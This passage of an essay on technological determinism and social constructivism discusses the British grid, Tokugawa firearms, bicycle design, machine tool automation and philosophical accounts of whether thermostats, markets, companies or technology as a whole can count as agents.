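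Events after the war fit the theory well at first. Two official committees had recommended a central authority, but Parliament was unwilling to force anyone to join. The government appointed Electricity Commissioners under an act of 1919, but they had no compulsory powers, according to Science Museum Group's *Electricity Commissioners*. They could hold consultations, but they met what Works in Progress calls "petty municipal rivalry". Very few joint schemes resulted, according to Western Power Distribution's *World War One and the electricity network*. Once the danger had passed, the councils went back to protecting their own revenue.

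Yet Britain built its national grid in peacetime. In 1925 an official inquiry found that only about 50 of 438 generating stations were of a suitable size and efficiency. Parliament created a Central Electricity Board the next year, and by 1933 the board was operating more than 4,000 miles of transmission lines. Economic competition probably contributed, since Britain had fallen behind the United States and Germany in electricity use per person, but Coleman argues that security mattered more to the government than cheap power. A connected network can send power around a station stopped by bombing, an accident, sabotage or a strike. Preparing for bombing is a good example of vicarious selection, because officials were responding to a war that had not yet happened. The concept doesn't cover preparations for strikes, since the opponents were British miners and power workers rather than another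 state.

Other countries also developed large connected systems, but they organised them differently. By 1932 eight holding companies controlled three-quarters of America's private generation projects. In the Ruhr, Germany had a mixture of public and private owners. Britain put a public board in charge of transmission and left the power stations with their existing owners. Competition may explain why all three countries connected their power stations, but not who owned them. Britain also needed a vote in Parliament to get its grid built.

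### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Portuguese travellers brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, according to the traditional account, during a long period of civil war. Japanese smiths were making copies within about two years, and by the 1590s about 30 per cent of the men in the army that invaded Korea carried firearms. In 1603 the Tokugawa family, which had defeated its main rivals, began to rule as shoguns, or hereditary military governors. They crushed their last serious enemies in 1615 and a large rebellion in 1637–8, and restricted contact with foreigners. Japan then had about two centuries without a major war.

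In Dafoe's account, the Japanese gave up most of their firearms during the Tokugawa peace because they no longer had to compete with anyone. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American warships to demand that Japan open its ports. The Japanese saw that they might lose their independence, and they rearmed.

The story of the abandoned guns became famous through *Giving Up the Gun*, a 1979 book by Noel Perrin, who taught English at Dartmouth College. Kirkus Reviews (1979) described the episode as "history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock". Perrin thought it showed that a country could renounce a weapon, which appealed to readers who hoped the world might give up nuclear weapons.

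Historians of Japan have rejected much of the story that the country gave up guns. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, sets out their evidence, most of it from records that local lords kept. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns and the warriors had 200. In parts of the Kumamoto domain, villagers had 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. After the rebellion of 1637–8, one lord confiscated 324 guns from surviving rebels, and his successor gave them back in 1639. The order of 1588 that told villagers to hand over their weapons was mainly meant to stop them carrying swords, which marked a man as a warrior.

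Villagers used their guns to hunt and to scare boar and deer away from the crops. Enomoto describes how villages decided who could be trusted with a gun, and took one away from a man they considered selfish. Lords and villagers had an informal understanding that they would not shoot at each other. When villagers brought guns to a protest, they fired them as signals. The Japanese had restrained the use of guns against people but had not gotten rid of guns.

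Dafoe's case is therefore wrong as usually told, but a narrower version holds. The Japanese kept their guns but largely stopped improving them. Gunsmiths lost most of their orders, and many went out of business or took up other work. A Dutch captain gave the shogun a flintlock in 1721, but Japanese soldiers kept using matchlocks, which need a burning cord to fire. Matchlocks were good enough for scaring boars, and nobody was preparing to fight an army with better guns. This is what the theory should predict, since weak competition removes the pressure to improve weapons but gives farmers no reason to discard a useful tool.

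Japan's rearmament also fits this pattern. The shogun's government had to let regional lords buy modern weapons, although some of them were old enemies of the Tokugawa. Refusing would have left the government exposed to foreign ships, while agreeing armed its rivals at home, and the last shoguns could not stay in control either way. Two of the strongest domains, Satsuma and Chōshū, led the movement that overthrew the shogunate in 1868, and the new government built a conscript army on European lines.

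However, competition was weak in Tokugawa Japan largely because the shoguns, the strongest competitors, had suppressed it. They kept the long peace partly by making regional lords spend much of their time in the capital and leave their wives and heirs there as hostages, which was so expensive that the lords had little money left for war. The shoguns also required gun-makers to be licensed.

### Where the theory is weak

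A theory based on competition can explain too much. If a technology spreads, the theory's defenders can say that it must have been an advantage, and if it disappears, that it must have been a handicap. Japan rearmed and kept its independence, which fits the theory, but if it had refused to rearm and become a colony, that would have fitted too. A historian therefore has to measure the advantage and the strength of the competition separately from the result, using figures such as the number of troops on a border or the coal burned per unit of electricity. There would then be evidence against the theory if governments under serious threat often rejected effective weapons for generations without losing anything by it, which is one reason why other cases of restraint matter.

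A technology's advantage may also come too late to affect the competition. American factories began to install electric motors in the late nineteenth century, but the large gains in productivity came mostly in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned their buildings around the motors. Firms that had gone bankrupt before then could not benefit. Competition can therefore favour the technology that performs better over the next few years, even if another would perform better over fifty years.

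Competition puts less pressure on firms in markets with good laws than war puts on states. A company that loses customers may close, but its owners and workers keep their legal rights and can usually start again, while a defeated state may cease to exist. A government can also impose the same limit on every firm at once. In 1847 the British Parliament restricted women and young people in textile mills to ten hours' work a day. A mill owner who had done this alone might have lost business to British rivals who kept longer hours, but the law applied to those rivals too. Opponents warned that foreign mills would take the trade instead, a serious objection because Parliament could not limit working hours abroad.

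The same difficulty limits Heilbroner's hope that stronger public control would end technological determinism. A national government can control competition inside its borders. No similar authority exists over competition between countries, or between AI developers in different countries, so the competitors have to agree on a rule and find a way to check that the others follow it. They can sometimes do this, but the theory cannot predict when. It treats the strength of competition as a given that people respond to, but people who see where a competition is leading may decide to change its terms.

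## The case that people choose their technologies

Competition may explain why a useful technology spreads, but a bicycle or a power station must take a particular form before it can compete. Constructivists study how it gets that form. They start with the period when several designs are on sale and people still disagree about what the technology is for, and they argue that groups of people settle the question.

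In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, the sociologists Pinch and Bijker (1984) turned the idea that people choose their technologies into a method. They borrowed from studies of science the rule that researchers should explain true and false beliefs in the same way. Applied to machines, the rule means that a historian can't simply say that one design succeeded because it worked and its rival failed because it didn't. People at the time often disagreed about what "working" meant, so the historian has to explain how they came to agree.

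### How the bicycle got its shape

The main example is the Ordinary, the high-wheeled bicycle later nicknamed the penny-farthing. Its pedals turned the front wheel directly, so each turn carried the rider forward by one circumference of the wheel. A 56-inch wheel gave about 4.5 metres a turn and a 40-inch wheel about 3.2. At 60 turns a minute, the larger wheel would travel at about 16 kilometres an hour and the smaller at about 11.5. But the rider sat almost directly above the centre of the wheel, so a large stone could throw him over the handlebars.

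Pinch and Bijker start by identifying the relevant social groups, the sets of people who share an understanding of the artifact. The Ordinary's riders were mostly young men with money and nerve, who cycled for sport. Polite society kept women to tricycles. In 1885 a magazine told one young lady that riding a bicycle was "not in itself sinful" and might be excusable if she had no other way to get to church. The anti-cyclists, who threw stones at riders and pushed sticks into their wheels, also count as a relevant group.

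These groups understood the same object so differently that they wanted opposite improvements. Pinch and Bijker call this interpretive flexibility. Young sportsmen saw the Ordinary as a fast, manly machine, and makers gave them even larger front wheels. Women and older men saw it as dangerous, so makers lowered the front wheel, moved the saddle back or put the small wheel in front. Nobody in 1880 could tell which of these designs would lead to the modern bicycle. Later historians emphasized Lawson's Bicyclette of 1879, which had a chain to the rear wheel, but it failed commercially. Some of the modified high-wheelers that the same historians treat as oddities went into commercial production.

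Closure is the end of such a disagreement. It can happen without the problem being solved, as long as the groups concerned think it has been. An advertisement for the Facile, a modified high-wheeler, promised "almost absolute safety", although engineers knew that riders were still at risk because they sat so high up and so far forward.

The argument over air-filled tyres ended because people changed their minds about which problem the tyre solved. Its inventor, John Boyd Dunlop, presented it as a way to reduce vibration. Sporting cyclists did not consider vibration a problem, the public laughed at the "sausage tyre", and many engineers expected it to slip on muddy roads. Then a racing bicycle with air tyres outpaced all its rivals, and handicappers soon had to give high-wheelers a considerable head start. Sporting cyclists and the public came to accept the tyre as a way to go faster. By 1898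 people took for granted that a "safety bicycle" was a low machine with a chain to the back wheel, a diamond-shaped frame and air tyres.

A determinist can tell the same story with much less room for choice. If a chain drive turns the back wheel twice for each turn of the pedals, a 28-inch wheel carries the rider as far with each turn as the 56-inch wheel of an Ordinary. Once makers combined this drive with the air tyre, the low bicycle was both faster and safer. Sportsmen and cautious riders could then buy the same machine even though they wanted different things. In that respect its success was fairly autonomous, since it would have happened under a wide range of intentions.

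Pinch and Bijker answer that track speed was not a natural test of a bicycle, since a racetrack is not much like an ordinary road. That is true, but the race persuaded people only because the tyre really was faster. In *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology*, Brey distinguishes strong constructivists, who explain technical change by social causes alone, from mild ones, who also consider the properties of the machine. The bicycle supports the mild version, because a machine's properties determine whether it passes the test that groups of people choose.

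The test can change again. In the 1970s, riders in northern California wanted to race down mountain tracks, which would have wrecked a light road bicycle. They fitted heavy old frames with better brakes and gears, and manufacturers later sold the result as the mountain bike. *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* (Rosen, 1993) applied the same method to this case.

### Two ways to automate a machine tool

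Nobody in the bicycle story had the power to impose a design on everyone else. The American historian David Noble studied a case in which one side had far more power. His *Social Choice in Machine Design* examines the automation of machine tools, the lathes and milling machines that cut metal into parts. After the Second World War, manufacturers wanted tools that could switch from one part to another without a machinist resetting them by hand. EBSCO lists several methods they considered, including the two most important to Noble's account.

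In record-playback, which General Electric developed in 1946 and 1947, a machinist made one part in the usual way while the machine recorded the movements. The machine could then repeat them to make copies. In numerical control, a programmer in an office turned the drawing of a part into numerical instructions, so that nobody had to make the part by hand first. The US Air Force paid for engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to develop this method between 1949 and 1959. The military spent $62 million on development alone, and the machines were too expensive for small firms.

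General Electric went through the largest strike in its history in 1946. Record-playback still needed a skilled machinist to do the recording, which the company's managers saw as a defect. Promoters of numerical control presented it as a "management system" that would take control of production away from the shop floor. In *Forces of Production* (1984), Noble concluded that industry had rejected equally promising methods because they left control with skilled workers.

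Noble also used this case to argue against the idea that the fittest technology survives. Competition can pick the better of two methods only if both get a fair trial, and here the Air Force paid for only one. This is a strong point against any theory that infers a technology's superiority from its success, but weaker proof that managers' wish for control was decisive. The Air Force needed aircraft parts with complicated curves, which were very hard to cut by hand, so there was often no good performance to record. Noble's argument about control is stronger for the simpler parts that made up most of the industry's work.

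Noble's book had a "distinctly polarized reception", according to the Society for the History of Technology. In an exchange in the New York Review of Books, the journalist James Fallows praised the history but thought Noble had overstated how far automation must oppress workers and strip them of skill. B. Kuttner, who ran a tool-making company in Michigan, wrote that large bureaucratic plants had fewer than 10 per cent of the installed machines, and that most were in small workshops, where they made the work more flexible.

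Later data partly support both sides. *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing* compares industries between 1970 and 2010. Those more exposed to computerised tools raised their output per worker and cut production jobs, though union members escaped these job losses. The productivity gain doesn't refute Noble, because the study could not compare numerical control with what record-playback might have become after fifty years of development. But the union members' experience shows that the same machines affected people differently depending on their bargaining power. In Norway, where the law gave workers a say in new technology, machinists at an arms factory in Kongsberg edited the programs themselves.

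### What an efficient design already takes for granted

The philosopher Andrew Feenberg argues that engineers can't simply pick the most efficient design, because efficiency alone never determines a design. On his account, Noble's managers were not an exception. Engineers choosing between workable designs have to weigh one drawback against another, as the delivery firm weighed time against fuel, but law, custom and old political struggles have often already settled which drawbacks count and who bears them. Feenberg calls the result a technical code, a social decision that has become so much a part of engineering practice that it looks purely technical.

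One of Feenberg's examples is the steamboat boiler. By his account, explosions on American steamboats killed or injured more than 5,000 people between 1816, when reformers first proposed regulation, and 1852, when it took effect. Safer boilers were possible, but they cost more.

Suppose a thin boiler costs $1,000 a year to own and a thick one of the same power costs $1,200. Each year the thin boiler has a 1 in 100 chance of exploding and doing $50,000 of harm to passengers, which averages $500 a year. The thick one hardly ever explodes. The thin boiler is cheaper if the owner doesn't have to pay for the harm, but if the law makes the owner pay, it costs $1,500 a year and the thick one is cheaper. The law has changed which boiler is efficient, even though the boilers themselves are the same.

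Feenberg makes the same argument about child labour. Makers built some textile machinery to suit the height of children, and British mill owners warned that limits on child labour would ruin them. Today no engineer in a rich country would count the lack of child workers as an inefficiency, because the political decision to limit child labour has become an unnoticed part of the standard.

Feenberg concludes that technology can be made more democratic if more of the people it affects help set these standards. Users sometimes change a technology without permission. In the early 1980s, the French telephone service began giving households small terminals called Minitels, on which they could look up telephone numbers and other information. Users found a way to send one another messages, and messaging became one of the network's most popular services.

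This is a good answer to Ellul, who thought that calculation left people nothing to decide, but it doesn't make every design equally open to choice. A boiler that costs more, burns more coal and explodes more often is a bad boiler under any code. Political choice is possible only between designs that are each better in some respect. Competition from foreign firms under a looser code narrows the choice further.

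### Close-up studies and large-scale studies

The historian Thomas Misa compared writers from several fields in *How Machines Make History, and How Historians (and Others) Help Them to Do So* (1988) and noticed that their conclusions about determinism depended heavily on the scale they studied. Those who surveyed whole industries or centuries tended to find that machines caused social change, while those who followed particular people through particular decisions did not.

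Misa traced the disagreement over technology's role in history to historians' methods. A historian writing about three centuries of industry cannot follow each decision, and so tends to assume that people acted rationally or that events had an underlying order. Machines then look like the cause of change. When historians read one company's letters, they find quarrels, bad guesses and alternatives the company nearly chose, and technology looks like the result of these.

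Constructivists and determinists disagree about which scale should have priority. A constructivist can say that only people make decisions, so a pattern visible only from a distance may come from what the historian left out. A determinist can reply that a close-up study is like interviewing the drivers in a traffic jam, which would produce accurate accounts, none of which would explain the length of the queue. Dafoe thinks each side can be right at its own scale. Misa recommended studying bodies between the two scales, such as manufacturers' associations, engineering societies and standards committees, where the decisions of individual firms become rules for an industry.

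Both kinds of study also use cases that favour their conclusions. Large-scale histories mostly cover technologies that survived, which makes the outcome look inevitable. Close-up studies often cover controversies, where people had more freedom than usual, and seldom examine the many decisions that everyone agreed on immediately.

The best evidence comes from combining the two scales, and neither deserves priority in general. A historian can study the same technology closely in several places and see whether different decisions led to different results, as Hughes did with electricity supply in Chicago, Berlin and London.

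### What belief in determinism does

Within the academic study of technology, the constructivists largely won. In *On Technological Determinism*, Dafoe examined the 20 works from each of three leading journals that ranked highest in a Google Scholar search for the phrase "technological determinism". Of these 60 works, 25 gave an explicit verdict on determinism, and 19 of those (76 per cent) were critical. The count doesn't show whether the critics are right, and it may exaggerate scholars' hostility to determinism, because people who hold similar views have reason to avoid the label.

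People outside the field have been much less persuaded by constructivism. In an essay quoted in *Technology and Society*, Winner observed about 25 years ago that people nearly everywhere outside the field still thought they had to "scramble to catch up" with technical change. Sally Wyatt, a scholar of digital culture, argued in 2008 that researchers should therefore study how people use determinism instead of just dismissing it. An employer who wants to cut staff, for instance, can say that the new machines leave no alternative. *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities* (Dotson, 2015) quotes Wyatt's warning that such talk puts technology "beyond political intervention and control". Wyatt also admitted that scholars of technology are all determinists in a sense, since they would have nothing to study if technology made no difference.

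Hecht and Allen's remark that belief in determinism has real consequences is part of the same argument. Dotson adds that people who hold this belief expect government only to help them adapt to new technology, not to steer it. In the mid-twentieth-century United States, promoters of "agribusiness" presented large-scale corporate farming as the inevitable next stage of agriculture. According to Dotson, this was one reason farm policy turned towards subsidising it.

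If belief can change the outcome in this way, the course of technology depends partly on what people think, which a hard determinist has to deny. But people also have reasons other than determinism for leaving technology alone. Vinton Cerf of Google seems to have coined the phrase "permissionless innovation" for the principle that people should be free to try new technologies unless somebody can show they will do serious harm. Its supporters agree that the consequences are uncertain but expect people to adapt, so refuting determinism would not change their minds. Dotson treats this view as a separate obstacle to democratic control, and a more sophisticated one than determinism.

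The American historian Leo Marx argued that the word "technology" makes it easy to overlook the people responsible. For most of the nineteenth century, English speakers talked about machines, inventions or the "mechanic arts". Marx argued that these terms no longer fitted once railways and telegraphs had grown into sociotechnical systems. "Technology" was vague enough to cover the companies and their staff as well as the machines. This vagueness also let people make the word the subject of a sentence and forget whom it stood for, as in "Technology is changing the way we work", which leaves out the employer.

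Leo Marx thought the word "technology" was hazardous because it encouraged people to leave decisions to something that cannot make them. Melman had the same worry about runaway weapons. Rewriting a sentence that treats technology as an actor is good advice when the sentence hides somebody who could have acted differently. But a vague noun can still refer to something real. People speak of inflation as if it did things, for example, and prices would rise just as fast if they spoke only of the shopkeepers who raise them.

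### People who had no part in the choice

Winner attacked constructivism in *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty* (1993), although he wanted more democratic control of technology and agreed that society shapes machines. A black box is a device that people use without knowing what goes on inside it, and constructivists had promised to open up technology and show the social choices inside it. Winner objected that they studied the groups who took part in a choice and overlooked those who were shut out of it. Powerful people may keep others out of a dispute and prevent some questions from being raised.

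The method makes it easy to overlook people affected by a technology. *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* explains that researchers identify relevant groups by looking for people who mention the artifact and give it a meaning. Researchers can find women cyclists and even the anti-cyclists this way. But the air tyre also increased the demand for rubber, and in the 1890s agents of King Leopold II of Belgium forced villagers in the Congo to collect it, killing and mutilating many. Few groups had more at stake in the tyre's success, yet the villagers had no say in it, and a historian working from English cycling magazines would never come across them.

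Winner also complained that constructivists explained where technologies came from but showed little interest in how those technologies affected people, or in whether they were good or bad. He was too harsh on the last point. Aibar replied in *The Evaluative Relevance of Social Studies of Technology* that a scholar can find many interpretations of a machine without thinking them all equally acceptable. People can still judge which technology serves a given goal better, but not on purely technical grounds.

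The charge about excluded groups was more serious, and some scholars sympathetic to constructivism accepted it. Klein and Kleinman (2002), in *The Social Construction of Technology*, proposed adding ideas from political economy and the sociology of organisations to draw attention to the money, rules and institutions that give some groups more influence than others. Noble had already taken this approach in his account of machinists who had a clear view of how to automate a machine tool but no say in what the Air Force would pay for.

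Winner's objection also limits what constructivism can prove against the idea of autonomous technology. Evidence that people chose a design shows that its form depended on somebody's intentions, but not that most of those who had to live with the design could have changed it. Numerical control had little autonomy with respect to the generals and executives who backed it, but a machinist at General Electric could do very little to stop it.

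## Whether a technical system without a will can be an agent

In Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Player Piano* (1952), engineers record the movements of a machinist called Rudy Hertz on tape and use the tape to do his job without him. Vonnegut had worked in publicity for General Electric, which developed this method, known as record-playback. Later, in a bar, Hertz puts a coin in a player piano, watches the keys go up and down, and says you can almost see a ghost sitting there. Winner takes the scene to show that the apparent life in a machine comes from people, since the piano repeats what a pianist once did and the tape repeats what Hertz did.

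### Machines imagined as alive

In some stories the machine has aims of its own, as in the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, where a defence computer takes over the United States and the Soviet Union and locks up its inventor. E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909) is more interesting because the Machine may not want anything. People live underground and depend on it for food, air and conversation, and it controls them only in the sense that they have forgotten how to live without it. A young man called Kuno crawls to the surface, finds that he can breathe there, and returns complaining that "The Machine develops—but not on our lines." When the Machine breaks down, its inhabitants die because nobody understands it well enough to repair it.

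Karl Marx used similar images for real factories. In *Capital* he described the machinery as a "mechanical monster" and the worker as its "living appendage". A single steam engine often drove every machine in the building, so the workers had to keep up with it. Marx also thought that workers put their lives into machines and products that belonged to somebody else, and then faced those things as a hostile power. Winner considers this the first coherent theory of autonomous technology, but only an interlude in Marx's larger argument. Soon after the passage about the monster, Marx points to a master who owns the machinery, profits from it and still controls the factory, even though the workers have lost control of it.

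Ellul and the philosopher Herbert Marcuse thought technical systems no longer needed a master. On their view, as Winner puts it, a ruling class may have only "a comfortable seat for the ride". Winner compares this with Edgar Allan Poe's 1835 investigation of a famous chess-playing automaton. Poe concluded, correctly, that a man was hiding inside. One of his reasons was that the automaton sometimes lost, which he wrongly thought a true machine would never do. Winner suggests that Poe would probably find nobody inside a modern technical system. But he would sometimes find someone, since General Groves deliberately built up the momentum of the nuclear weapons system, and Cyrus McCormick chose his moulding machines to break a union.

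Winner argues that stories about living machines show human activity cut off from human direction. This explains why the machines seem alive without assuming that they are. He also finds in many of the stories the idea that people lose whatever they put into a machine. That is less convincing, because Hertz still had his skill after the engineers recorded it. He lost his job because the people who owned the tape decided to let him go.

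If human activity continues without anyone directing it, the technical system might be directing it, or nothing might be. To decide which, we need to know what makes something an agent.

### Intentions and predictions

On the standard philosophical view, behaviour is an action if certain mental states, such as an intention, cause it or are part of it. The philosopher Kenneth Silver starts from this view in asking whether groups can act. On this view, an action can have unintended results. In an example that Donald Davidson made famous in 1963, a man flips a switch to light a room and unknowingly alerts a prowler. Because he flipped the switch on purpose, alerting the prowler was also something he did, although he did not intend it.

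The Skolt herders, similarly, bought snowmobiles on purpose and so helped to end their old way of life. On the standard view, the herders and the people who sold them the machines were the only agents involved, because neither a snowmobile nor "technology" has intentions. The sociologist Max Weber held a similar view of organisations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *methodological individualism*, he accepted that people talk of companies and states as if they were persons, but thought sociologists should treat them solely as results of what individuals do.

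In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) proposed a test that does not require us to look for a mind first. He distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we work out its behaviour from its materials and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume it will do what its maker designed it to do, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict it will do whatever serves those wants.

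Often the only practical way to predict a chess computer's moves is to treat it as having beliefs and desires. Few players could predict its next move from the voltages in its circuits, but they can assume that it wants to win and will not take a knight if it would lose a rook by doing so. Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict in this way, over a wide range of cases, really has beliefs and desires.

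If a system is an agent whenever we can predict its behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it, far too many things seem to qualify. Dennett gives the example of the lectern in his lecture room. We could say that it believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it will not move. But we already knew that, and chose the belief and the desire to fit. Attributing beliefs and desires in this way, which Dennett calls taking the intentional stance, counts in favour of agency only when it helps us predict something we could not easily have predicted otherwise.

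Dennett denies that this makes agency depend on how clever the observer is. He imagines Martians who can calculate the path of every particle on Wall Street, and so could predict each movement of a stockbroker's finger as he telephones an order for 500 shares in General Motors. But the broker could have placed the order with different movements, or somebody else could have placed it, and the effect on the market would have been much the same. Martians who did not see this would have missed a real pattern.

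Autonomy without intention also involves outcomes that stay the same while details vary, but the details are of a different kind. The broker's order has the same effect whichever finger he uses, as long as he wants the shares, whereas the traffic jam is the same length whatever the drivers want, as long as there are too many cars for the road. We would learn nothing more by treating the jam as an agent that wants to grow than by counting the cars. The jam therefore fails Dennett's test for the same reason as the lectern, even though it is highly autonomous.

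Dennett was willing to apply the intentional stance to a thermostat. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, wanted a stricter condition. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many signals. No single chemical process is likely to cover all of this behaviour and nothing else, so we learn something by saying that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will get it. A simple thermostat always works the same way, by closing a switch when the temperature falls. Describing the switch covers every case, so saying what the thermostat wants adds nothing. Bennett's condition is a useful addition to Dennett's test because it separates a system with a goal from one that has a single fixed response.

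### How a court can reject its judges' view

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some organisations are agents in their own right. They mean that such a group represents how things are, has aims, and can act on both. Part of their case rests on a voting problem that the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager (2004) had named the doctrinal paradox.

Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, gives the example of three judges who must decide whether a defendant is liable for breaking a contract. The law says that the defendant is liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant's conduct breached it, and not otherwise. The judges vote as follows:

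| | Was there a valid contract? | Was there a breach? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | No |
| Judge B | No | Yes | No |
| Judge C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority view is inconsistent even though each judge's own views are consistent. If the judges vote only on liability, the defendant wins by two to one. If they vote instead on whether there was a contract and whether it was breached, and apply the law to the results, the court finds both a contract and a breach. The defendant then loses, although two of the three judges believe the defendant is not liable.

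Pettit also describes a company owned by its three workers, who must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the equipment would work and they can afford to lose the pay rise. Each worker doubts a different one of these, so each condition gets two votes out of three. If they vote on each condition separately, the company is committed to a sacrifice that all three oppose.

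A group can get into the same difficulty over time. A board might vote in March to build a factory and in May to protect the dividend, then find in June that most directors oppose the loan that both decisions require. The board must either contradict itself or adopt a policy that most of its members dislike. Pettit argues that a group with a purpose will usually have to choose consistency, at least if it wants others to take its commitments seriously. A group that chooses consistency has a view of its own and reasons for holding it.

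List and Pettit (2001), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, showed that the problem is general. As List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, restates their theorem, no voting procedure can meet all of these conditions when the questions are logically connected in the way the judges' questions are:

1. It accepts any combination of views, as long as each member's own views are complete and consistent.
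2. It gives every member equal weight.
3. It settles each question by the votes on that question alone, and by the same rule for every question.
4. It always gives the group a complete and consistent set of views.

Majority voting on every question breaks the fourth condition. Voting on the contract and the breach, and then deducing liability from the results, breaks the third, because the votes on liability no longer count.

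List also found that majority voting gives consistent answers if there is an odd number of members and they can stand in a line so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no. The majority then agrees with the person in the middle on every question, and since that person's answers are consistent, the majority's are too. The three judges cannot form such a line. Judge C would have to stand in the middle to keep the yes votes together on the first two questions, but on liability C votes yes and the judges on either side vote no. Groups whose members disagree along a single scale, such as from cautious to bold, may always avoid the paradox.

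The paradox is weaker evidence for group minds than Pettit suggests. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports an empirical test that found no break between a group's attitudes and those of its members. On its account, the paradox is evidence about the design of institutions, and people may expect less consistency from a majority vote than from a person. Anyone who knows the voting rule and the members' votes can also calculate what the group will decide, without supposing that it has a mind.

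But the paradox does show that an organisation can act on a policy nobody in it wanted. Even if all three workers came to dislike the pay cut much more, the result would be the same as long as they kept their rule and their opinions about the three conditions. Their decision has some autonomy from their wishes, though they could end that autonomy by changing the rule.

### Speed bumps and the wants of technology

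The French sociologist Bruno Latour used a much broader idea of an actor, which includes anything that makes a difference to what happens, even if it has no intentions. A speed bump is an actor if people drive differently with it than without it. Latour thought that objects can permit, encourage or hinder what people do, but do not determine it. He wanted sociologists to study these influences instead of deciding in advance that only people matter.

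Latour's best argument is about how power lasts. He drew on Shirley Strum's research on baboons, which keep their places in the group through grooming, alliances and occasional threats. Baboons have to keep renewing these relationships because they have little else to maintain their positions. A human landlord has walls, locks and a written lease, which keep other people out even while the landlord is asleep. A sociologist would have trouble explaining the landlord's power without including the lock.

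On Latour's definition, technical systems act, but so does every hammer and kettle. The definition helps to list everything that contributed to an outcome, but it does not distinguish an autopilot, which corrects its course, from a speed bump, which stays in place. Latour's "actor" therefore means roughly what this reference has called something with causal power.

In *What Technology Wants* (2010), Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, claims that technology has wants. He attributes them to the "technium", his word for the worldwide system of technology, including culture, law and software. He means something closer to a plant growing towards light, or a robot looking for a socket when its battery runs low, than to a conscious wish. The wants he lists include efficiency, complexity, diversity, specialisation, ubiquity, freedom and beauty.

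The robot is a fair example of wanting in a thin sense. If someone blocks its path to one socket, we can predict from its need for power that it will try another route or another socket. Such predictions are much harder to make from Kelly's list, because almost any invention fits one of the wants on it. A tool for one rare kind of surgery would show that technology wants specialisation, and a phone that everyone owns would show that it wants ubiquity. As with Dennett's lectern, we can choose the desire after we have seen the result.

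### A thermostat, a market, a company and technology as a whole

These accounts are easier to compare if we ask the same questions about each system. Does it hold some outcome steady when disturbed? Does any part of it represent that outcome? Can it respond to reasons, meaning that it changes course because somebody has given it a good argument for doing so?

A thermostat set to 20 degrees holds a room at that temperature, turning on the boiler if someone opens a window. The setting on the dial represents the outcome, but only in a very limited way. Dennett notes that the same device could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train if an engineer connected it to different equipment, so nothing inside it is specifically about heat. He then imagines giving it an eye that can recognise shivering people, enough geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is cold, and the ability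 to buy its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. With each addition, there are fewer other jobs it could do, and it makes more sense to say that it has beliefs about the temperature of a room. An AI agent that can read messages and buy things is closer to this improved device than to an ordinary thermostat, which cannot respond to reasons, such as an argument that 18 degrees would be better for the climate.

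A market also responds to disturbances. Suppose that at a price of p dollars a sack, buyers want 120 − 10p sacks of coffee and growers offer 20p. These amounts are equal at $4, when 80 sacks are sold. If a frost halves what growers offer at any price, the new price is $6 and buyers get 60 sacks. The price has risen by half and sales have fallen by a quarter, but the market has again matched what people want to buy with what others want to sell. Nothing in the market represents this match as a target, and it has no dial for setting one. The buyers and growers respond to reasons, but nobody can present the market itself with an argument that coffee should be cheaper.

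A company comes much closer to being an agent. Its budget may include a profit target, and if sales fall, its managers may cut costs, raise prices or drop a product. No single mechanism accounts for such different responses, so a company meets Bennett's condition, which the thermostat fails. A company can also respond to reasons. If an engineer writes to the board that a product is dangerous, the directors can discuss the letter and withdraw the product. The directors do the thinking, and the company would do nothing without them. But its rules determine whether the letter reaches them and what they may do about it, and their decision binds managers who disagree.

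Technology as a whole does badly on all three questions. Dafoe points out that some of its long-run trends have resumed after wars, but it is hard to name an outcome that it holds steady, and Ellul himself denied that it had the feedback to correct itself. Companies and governments set targets for particular technologies, but no part of the whole represents a goal for all of it. There is also no body that could hear an argument about its direction and act on the answer. Technology as a whole is therefore an agent only in Latour's sense, and perhaps in Kelly's.

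The lack of an agent does not make technology any easier to control, and can make it harder. People can argue with a company, sue it or replace its directors. They cannot do any of this to a market or to technology as a whole, so to redirect either one they have to change the conditions under which a great many people act.

### When a useful effect explains nothing

People often infer that a system has a purpose because something in it is useful to the system. In *Ulysses and the Sirens*, the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster criticized Marxists for reasoning this way when they assumed that every institution in a capitalist society exists because it serves capitalism. If an institution seemed to harm capitalism now, they could say that it would help later. A writer can find a benefit in almost anything by changing the time frame.

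Elster's main objection is that a practice's benefit comes after the practice, so the benefit alone cannot explain it. The explanation also needs a feedback mechanism through which the benefit keeps the practice going. Without one, the benefit may be an accident, or the benefit and the practice may have a common cause.

In one of Elster's examples, labour-saving machinery, the benefit to capitalists as a class does not explain what any of them does. Some Marxists argued that when wages rise, new inventions tend to replace workers because this serves the capitalist class by reducing the demand for labour and holding wages down. But if one of 1,000 equal-sized employers replaces half its workers, the total demand for labour falls by only 0.05 per cent, so that employer can hardly expect to bring wages down. It will buy the machines only if they save it money directly. It also has no special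 reason to look for inventions that save labour because, as the economist W. E. G. Salter pointed out, a firm gains just as much from saving a dollar on equipment.

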